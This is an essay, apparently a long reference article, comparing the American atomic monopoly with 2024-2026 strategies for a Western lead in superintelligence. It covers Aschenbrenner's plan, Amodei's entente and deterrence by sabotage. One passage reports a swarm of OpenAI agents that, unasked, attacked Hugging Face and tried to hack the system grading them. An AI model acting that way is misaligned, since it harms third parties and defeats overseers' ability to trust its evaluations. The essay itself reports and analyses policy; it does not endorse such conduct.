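# The American nuclear monopoly in strategies for a Western AI lead, 2024–2026

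## The atomic monopoly and the AI strategies that cite it

From July 1945 to August 1949, a period historians call the atomic monopoly, the United States was the only country that had atomic bombs. Several AI strategies published since 2024 cite this period to argue that the United States and its allies should be the first to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), or should at least stop any other state from building it alone. These arguments are based partly on what the United States did with the bomb during those years and partly on the treaties and threats that came later.

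### From Trinity to the first Soviet test

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, carried out its first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. In August, American crews dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) puts the yields at 21 kilotons for Trinity, 15 for Hiroshima and 21 for Nagasaki. A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The dates below come from *Espionage During the Manhattan Project*, part of a history of the American nuclear weapons complex.

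- 14 June 1946: the United States presents the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan an international authority would take charge of atomic energy, and the Americans would give up their bombs only at a later stage. The Soviet Union refuses.
- 1 August 1946: President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which moves the bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.
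- 12 March 1947: Truman asks Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey, to help them resist communism.
- February 1948: Czechoslovakia comes under communist rule.
- 24 June 1948: the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin, and the Americans answer with an airlift.
- April 1949: twelve Western states found NATO.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 23 September 1949: Truman tells the public about the test. An American weather plane had picked up the radioactivity east of Kamchatka on 3 September.

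Most of the opening moves of the Cold War took place during the monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin before it had a bomb, so the monopoly did not stop it from defying the United States. It is harder to tell whether the monopoly stopped it from doing something worse, because nobody can observe what it would have done if the United States had not had the bomb.

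### How many bombs there were

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly. An appendix to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present (RDD-7)* gives the official count. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard reference work of American historical statistics, gives higher figures.

| Year | Official count | Total yield, megatons (official) | Bombs built that year (official) | Gartner's count |
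|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 123 | 235 |

In three of the five years, Gartner's number is more than double the official one. The most likely reason is that the two series may count on different days of the year. *Espionage During the Manhattan Project* dates the official nine bombs to June 1946, and each of Gartner's figures falls between the official figure for its own year and the official figure for the next (his 32 for 1947, for example, lies between 13 and 50). This explanation is an inference from the numbers. The official figures could also change, since the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* includes a warning that later reviews may revise them.

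On either count, the growth came late. By the official figures, American plants built 179 bombs in these five years, 166 of them in 1948 and 1949. The United States had about nine bombs when it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations and about fifty when it faced the Berlin blockade. The weapons were also clumsy. The Nagasaki type weighed around 10,000 pounds, and *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first means of delivery as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. Any claim that the monopoly was a time of overwhelming power should specify the year, because that description fits 1949 much better than 1946.

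Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the Atomic Energy Act's main author. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked. He said only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. Voters and most legislators were therefore judging the worth of the monopoly without knowing how many bombs the country had. Norris dates the official release of the figures to 1993.

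The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly but not American superiority. The Soviet Union had exploded one device, while the United States had about 170 bombs and was building more than a hundred a year. People who write about "the monopoly years" sometimes blur the difference between being the only country with the bomb and having more bombs than a rival. Lessons from the late 1940s may not apply to the 1950s, or vice versa.

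### Three strategies

The most direct of the AI strategies is to win the AI race and then offer terms to other countries. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States must reach superintelligence well ahead of China and then use its position to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favors a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in AI together and bargain from strength with the states outside it. He calls this coalition the entente.

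The remaining strategy is deterrence by threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a datacentre. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after the other has struck first.

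### Why the writers choose this precedent

The atomic monopoly is the only modern case of one state alone holding a weapon this powerful. Other military leads have been narrower. Situational Awareness argues that a country can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country could not make up for lacking superintelligence, and that those who had it would wield "complete dominance over those who don't". He finds a comparable advantage only at the start of the atomic age.

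Hendrycks and colleagues reject comparisons of AI to electricity, ordinary software and the printing press because these leave out the danger to national security. They compare it instead to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which have civilian uses but can also kill on a vast scale. They liken the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP, to the several "AI Manhattan Projects" that large corporations now finance. They think AI chips are similarly important today to uranium, which put the states that secured it in a position to negotiate treaties and limit the spread of the bomb.

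*International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons on governing dangerous inventions. According to the study, radical plans for international control won broad support, but that support could be "tenuous and cynical", and policymaking looked more like muddling through than strategy.

The precedent should be treated with care because it is a single case, with one leader and one main rival, so nobody can tell from it which features of the outcome were typical and which were luck. The American government also owned the bombs, whereas private companies own the leading American AI models, so a president who wanted to use the models in a bargain would first have to get control of them. The strategies also often draw on a later period, after the monopoly had ended. Situational Awareness, for example, recommends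 "the path we took with nukes", by which it means offering help with civilian nuclear technology in return for a nonproliferation regime, the treaties, inspections and export rules that are supposed to stop the weapon from spreading. The United States made that exchange in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, so the American monopoly cannot have been what made it work.

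### Leads, advantages, chips and weights

In this debate, a lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. The atomic lead lasted four years and about a month, from Trinity to the Soviet test. The length of a lead can only be forecast until the rival catches up. AI strategists mostly think in shorter spans. Situational Awareness contrasts a lead of two years with one of two months, and argues that a country only two months ahead would have no time to slow down and check whether its systems were safe.

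A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. It differs from a lead, which is measured in time, and how much power a lead of a given length provides depends on the technology. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. With a "strategic monopoly", it would also overturn the nuclear balance and have its rivals at its mercy.

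By these definitions, the United States certainly had a lead from 1945 to 1949, but it is much less clear that it had a decisive strategic advantage. With nine bombs, or even fifty, it could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but it did not get the Soviet Union to accept its plan for controlling atomic energy. Sole possession of the bomb is therefore not enough to support Aschenbrenner's comparison with the atomic age. He also needs superintelligence to give its owner more usable power than the early bomb did. He argues that it would, but that argument has to rest on claims about AI rather than on the history of the monopoly.

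An AI leader has to hold on to its compute and its model weights. Compute is the processing power, chiefly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The bomb had no close counterpart to weights. A government that stole the bomb's design still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, while a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

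### The chain of claims

The case for seeking a lead and bargaining from it depends on five claims:

1. The United States and its allies can gain a lead in superintelligence.
2. The lead will last long enough for them to use it.
3. It will give them leverage over their rivals, above all China.
4. The rival will accept the terms that they offer.
5. Nobody will attack first while all this is going on.

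Aschenbrenner's plan depends on all of these claims. So does the entente strategy, although a coalition may find the lead easier to gain and harder to manage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterrence through sabotage, rejects the claim that nobody will attack. It bases its policy on the view that rivals will attack a bid for dominance, so no sensible state should make one.

Because the plan fails if any one claim is false, moderate confidence in each claim leaves rather little confidence in the whole. If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The 80% figure is illustrative, but even at 90% the chance is only about 59%.

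The claims also conflict with each other. A lead gives more leverage the more it frightens a rival, but a frightened rival has more reason to attack before it is too late. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they could be used. If he is right, the leverage would be enormous. But a planner in Beijing who reads the essay and believes it has a strong motive for a preventive attack, to stop a rival from gaining that capability.

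No such attack took place in either direction between 1945 and 1949, but this offers only limited comfort, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in those years with which to threaten American laboratories and plants. China has a nuclear arsenal now and would have it throughout any race to superintelligence.

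## Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and offer terms afterwards

Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* relates his account that he was dismissed for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI treated as a leak. He launched the essays alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), so he had a financial interest in the subject. He sets out the plan in two of the essays. "The Free World Must Prevail" explains why the United States has to win and what it should do afterwards, and "The Project" describes the government programme through which he expects it to win.

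### The size of the advantage

Aschenbrenner bases his plan on his belief that superintelligence would give its owner the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a gap in technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis were also dug in, and an attacker would normally want three to five times the defender's manpower. But the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Situational Awareness reports that the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft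 and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He doesn't spell out the conversion, but it follows from the speed he assumes. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead equals ten years of weapons development, so two or three years equal the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would equal only about 20 months. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If AI made military research three times faster instead of ten, a two-year lead would equal six years, far less than the coalition had.

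The coalition had also built its better weapons and trained with them before the war began, whereas a superintelligence that designs a better missile still needs somebody to make it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this objection from sceptics, who expect procurement and production to slow down even brilliant ideas. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve the production problem. He adds that if AI progress is very fast, the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, because they could shut down an older military by hacking it.

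Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War does not show how a war with a nuclear-armed opponent would go. Against such an opponent, Aschenbrenner relies on possible inventions: sensors that could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for every missile launched. The political scientist James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues summarise, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Nobody can test this yet, but if China could still destroy American cities, it would not have to accept American terms.

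A country can also win a war without getting its rival to do what it wants afterwards. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

### Spending part of the lead

Aschenbrenner wants the lead for safety as well as for power. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster, and he thinks the developers will at times no longer understand what they are building. He says a country with a long lead could then use some of it to wait six months, for instance, or to move a large share of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

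A country with a 24-month lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind.

But if a lead of mere months can be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might be, using six months of it on safety would greatly weaken the government's bargaining position. At ten years of progress per year, six months equals five years of weapons development. The government would also need to know how long its lead was, which depends on what the rival is doing in secret. Aschenbrenner acknowledges how hard this would be. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay because their safety measurements look ambiguous, when they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

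### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner would wait to offer terms until "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", because he thinks any earlier agreement would collapse when one party made a secret dash for superintelligence. He models the terms on the nuclear bargain. The United States would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety rules.

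"The Project" has more detailed terms for a broad group of countries, which need not be democracies. The United States and its allies would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against these countries. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept restrictions on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

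Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it will know that it can't win. He also wants the offer made before a desperate rival tries to sabotage or attack the Western effort, which makes the timing difficult. If the offer comes too soon, China may still hope to win. But he also predicts a limited period before the leader's advantage becomes permanent, during which rivals will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters. Beijing will probably realize that America is going to win at the same time as Washington does.

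Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan was meant to work. As they read it, the United States has to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. Aschenbrenner would probably reject the second half of that description, since he offers noninterference. But he also wants to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and he does not explain what the United States would do if China refused.

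### The Project

Aschenbrenner doesn't believe private companies could carry out a plan like this. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't think it would require outright nationalisation, and compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing. The leading AI companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

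Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project mainly to show that governments act late, but forcefully once they start. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that an atomic bomb was possible, but few people believed him. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter that Szilard had drafted, and the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Even then, Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research and waited months for it. In 1941 the committee spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began that December. Szilard believed that official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner expects a similar pattern with AI, and hopes the government will intervene a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, while there is still time to secure the laboratories.

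Aschenbrenner departs from the Manhattan Project in suggesting that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the original project.

Aschenbrenner models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The sharing stopped soon after the war. He would bring in Britain for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which has its headquarters there, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members for their industry. He thinks the allies would also be a check on how the United States used superintelligence.

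Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, doesn't see how someone who leans libertarian, respects inherited institutions and is fairly optimistic about alignment ends up calling for a wartime state project in peacetime. Aschenbrenner says he was wary of government involvement in AI himself until he joined an AI laboratory. He now thinks it would be reckless to trust the head of a start-up with the most powerful weapon, and more cautious to leave it with courts, a legislature and a military that have restrained power for centuries.

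### What Washington took up

Five months after the essays came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the national security side of trade with China, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear authority, and the funding, to contract with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Their definition of AGI includes surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", so they were asking for something close to superintelligence.

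The commissioners' recommendation covers only the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan. It proposes contracts and priority for winning the race, but doesn't propose using the lead to improve safety or offering terms to China.

It's hard to say how much Aschenbrenner influenced American policymakers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national superintelligence programme, credits his essays with bringing the idea into the mainstream, but notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the racing strategy, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in December 2024 that the idea had not yet had much effect on American military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. In February 2025, Axios (2025) described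 a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little intention in Congress or the Trump administration of regulating the AI industry.

By October 2026 American leaders had adopted much of Aschenbrenner's language but less of his programme. President Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration said it was pursuing "global AI dominance". But Rendall and colleagues did not see the level of secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Aschenbrenner had praised the export controls on AI chips as prescient, and the government has since loosened them repeatedly, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. OpenAI and Meta have not merged their work into a national effort. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre in about 2026 or 2027. Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 New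 York Times article with a headline describing Washington as a place that "stirs, but mostly slumbers". His forecast for the government project runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed yet.

Safety has fared worst of all the parts of the plan. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that the dismissals of federal staff in early 2025 removed most of the government's AI employees, including those who worked on safety. Aschenbrenner justifies the lead largely by the safety work it would allow. This is a serious problem for him, because a government that values the lead for its own sake has no reason to give up any of it for that work.

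### Whether the plan helps create the race

Some critics argue that Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about the race he describes. They draw on securitisation theory, from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security issue only when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that would be unthinkable in ordinary politics.

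Officials who think the nation is in danger turn to secrecy, military strength and staying ahead, whereas joint restraint looks more sensible to those who think humanity is in danger. Nathan Sears, who studied how the great powers have dealt with threats to humanity since the atomic bomb, found that the national view tends to prevail. The critics say Aschenbrenner clearly takes that view, and they doubt that officials who have come to see AI as a contest for national survival would agree to slow down halfway through it. If they are right, his plan encourages a way of thinking that would keep officials from using the lead as he intends.

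Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks governments will take over superintelligence, whether or not anyone wants them to, because the technology will frighten them. This is a weak defence on its own, because he also tells American officials that they must win, and they can help make his forecast come true. A better reply is that the frightening facts don't depend on his essays, since Chinese officials can watch American models improve for themselves.

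The evidence about China partly supports the critics. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, so he did not claim that China was already racing. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel forced to start racing if the story takes hold.

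But a secret Chinese programme would look much the same from outside as no programme, and Aschenbrenner would say that the United States could lose its lead while waiting for proof. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether it would be worse to prepare and risk starting a race that China never meant to run, or to wait and risk losing a real one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the two premises of the racing argument and try to show that these premises count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

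If both are true, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack datacentres or chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. They can think of only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is. But then there is no rival to race against.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because such a project would need huge amounts of construction and electricity, which others can observe.
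- China believes it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no margin to spend on safety.

This is a strong objection to the two-year lead that is supposed to make the plan safe. Chinese spying doesn't resolve the problem, because stealing the research would erase the lead and failing to steal it would make an attack more tempting. Aschenbrenner's best reply is his offer, since a rival that can get acceptable terms has less reason to risk war. But the offer only helps if China believes the terms before the United States becomes too strong to be held to them.

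Katzke and Futerman also argue that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. If capabilities grow gradually, other states can build their own systems and keep up, so the lead never becomes lasting dominance. But a sudden leap would leave people the least time to develop ways of controlling the new systems. If control failed, the escaped system would, by the plan's own assumption, be stronger than any army.

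Their third worry is that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner fears this from the heads of private companies, so he wants a government chain of command. That is a good argument against private control, but a chain of command offers less protection against a president who commands the project, particularly if the project has moved too fast for Congress or the courts to follow.

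Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, where each side would rather hold back if the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but that contradicts their text.) Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. It can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. On these numbers, holding back is better even with little trust, as long as *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

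But the numbers are only illustrative, and Aschenbrenner would dispute them, because he expects the United States to do well out of a race if it starts early and guards its secrets. Suppose an American official who agrees with him values both countries racing at 5 instead of 1, and racing alone at 6. The official would then hold back only if the chance of China doing the same was above 5/9, or about 56%. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the official would race even if certain that China would hold back. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

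Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can have good reason to race. In one of their examples, the United States believes it has a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, which is demanding but far less than certainty.

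They think inspectors could manage this because superintelligence would require the largest datacentres, which satellites can see, and because inspectors could tell such a project apart from most civilian AI. The second point is doubtful while commercial companies are developing the most capable general-purpose systems. They also admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. That would make an early treaty harder to enforce, but it would be just as much of a problem for the nonproliferation regime that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to impose after it has won.

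## Amodei's entente of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to make offers to one country after another until only its worst adversaries remain outside. The coalition would make these offers all along, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win before making its offer. Most of Amodei's essay is about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. The entente takes up a few paragraphs, and he calls it his "current guess".

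He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it will also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. So he thinks democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is roughly what other writers call superintelligence. His plan has four stages:

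1. The coalition secures its supply chain and builds up its AI quickly, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
2. It uses AI to gain military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries, which in return support its strategy for promoting democracy.
4. Its adversaries, by now isolated, decide that they are better off taking the same bargain and giving up the competition.

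Amodei hopes the entente could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union dissolved. But the United States had no nuclear monopoly in 1991. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed from within, and historians still argue about how much American military pressure contributed. The years of the American monopoly therefore offer little support for his picture of success.

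### The threat and the inducement

Amodei calls military superiority the stick and the shared benefits the carrot. The coalition would at first use the stick only on adversaries, to convince them that they can't conquer or sabotage it and would lose if they fought it. It would offer the carrot to countries on neither side, and each one that joined would leave the adversaries with fewer partners. The coalition would use both on the same government only in the last stage.

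That government will take the bargain if the benefits, minus what it loses by giving up the competition, are worth more than what it expects to get by carrying on as a rival. The carrot raises the value of the benefits, and the stick and the chip controls lower what it expects to get as a rival.

Amodei says little about *C*, which could be very large for the leaders of an autocracy. In the same essay he hopes that democracies will use their better AI to give people in autocracies information that their governments can't block. He imagines everyone there having an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. A ruler who expected this would see the bargain as a slower way of losing power. Aschenbrenner's offer is more attractive in this respect because it includes a promise not to interfere.

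The inducement is more likely to work on countries that have no AI project of their own to give up. Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. But countries that received nuclear help promised to use it peacefully, while Amodei's partners would have to support the promotion of democracy, which a monarchy might refuse to do even if it would readily accept inspectors.

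### The RAND connection

In a footnote, Amodei credits a forthcoming paper called "entente strategy" from RAND, the American research institute known for its early work on nuclear strategy, and says it lays out roughly the strategy he describes. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, so Amodei's few paragraphs are the main public statement of the idea. It is hard to know how much of it came from RAND or what reservations its researchers had.

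RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) supports the case for a coalition. Allies such as Japan have advanced AI, control important parts of the supply chain, can open or close their markets to foreign AI, and have ties with influential third countries. But Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, warn that an all-out race would endanger American security. They would rather make the AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

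In the crisis exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an "entente". The word there seems to mean an understanding with the rival, nearly the opposite of Amodei's alliance against one.

### From a bargain to containment

The offer to adversaries was less prominent in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026. He wrote that a democratic coalition with the best AI could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly to prevent biological weapons.

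From the late 1940s, the American policy of containment aimed to stop the Soviet Union from expanding. Its advantage over the original entente is that the rival doesn't have to agree to anything. But the coalition would have to maintain containment for as long as the rival remained dangerous, so it would need a lasting lead. Amodei doubts that the chip controls can provide one. He thinks they could hold China back for a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips.

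Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI partly because he doesn't trust nuclear deterrence to protect a country that falls behind. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without clearly justifying a nuclear response. Or it might attack with drones and bet that the victim wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Amodei isn't sure that any of this would work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it won't.

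If a democracy can't count on its nuclear weapons against a Chinese "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's term for powerful AI, China's leaders could conclude that they can't count on theirs against an American one. Amodei concedes in a footnote that disagreement over whether deterrence still works could make nuclear conflict harder to avoid. He doesn't discuss what China might do about an American lead it regards as a threat to its survival.

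In the January essay, Amodei is also more wary of the coalition's own members. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he fears most, after the Chinese Communist Party. Undemocratic countries with large datacentres come third and AI companies fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, legislatures and a military chain of command to restrain the government. Amodei points out that these restraints depend partly on people being able to refuse orders, and that a handful of officials with a drone army would not need anyone else's cooperation.

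Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case, because a democracy may need them against an invader. The coalition would therefore have to build some of the tools he fears most and rely on its own laws to prevent their use at home.

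### The bargain returns

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, sets a target lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company estimates the current lead at "at least several months". It presents the larger lead as a precondition for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, and expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the American advantage is large. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends, although Amodei has also asked for regulation that would bind Anthropic.

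In June, Amodei gave his fullest account of the coalition since 2024, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that AI resets all geopolitical strategy as nuclear weapons did, "but potentially even more so". He suggests that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other and share the economic benefits of AI.

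The terms of membership had changed since 2024. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, but would keep full authority over their own affairs. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Many governments would find this easier to accept than helping to promote democracy, but China's leaders would still have to give up surveillance tools they already use to stay in power.

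### The call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. In his January essay, he had written that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He gives two reasons for the change. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and also tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

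He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but at a pace that lets safety work keep up.

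Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei still wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China, and that he sees the size of the American lead as a limit on how far they can slow down by themselves. Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this claim "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances should matter so little by comparison.

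Amodei chose the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as his arms control precedent, as Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times. The United States and the Soviet Union began the talks in 1969 and agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers and limit missile defences. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, and each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

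The superpowers reached the SALT agreements when they were close to parity, two decades after the American monopoly ended, so SALT offers no evidence that a large lead, which Amodei's strategy seeks, makes a rival more willing to sign. It may even suggest that a rival signs more readily when the terms don't confirm its inferiority. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Falcucci thinks Amodei makes agreement even harder by describing China as a military threat to the West's existence while inviting it to negotiate.

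### Tegmark's objection

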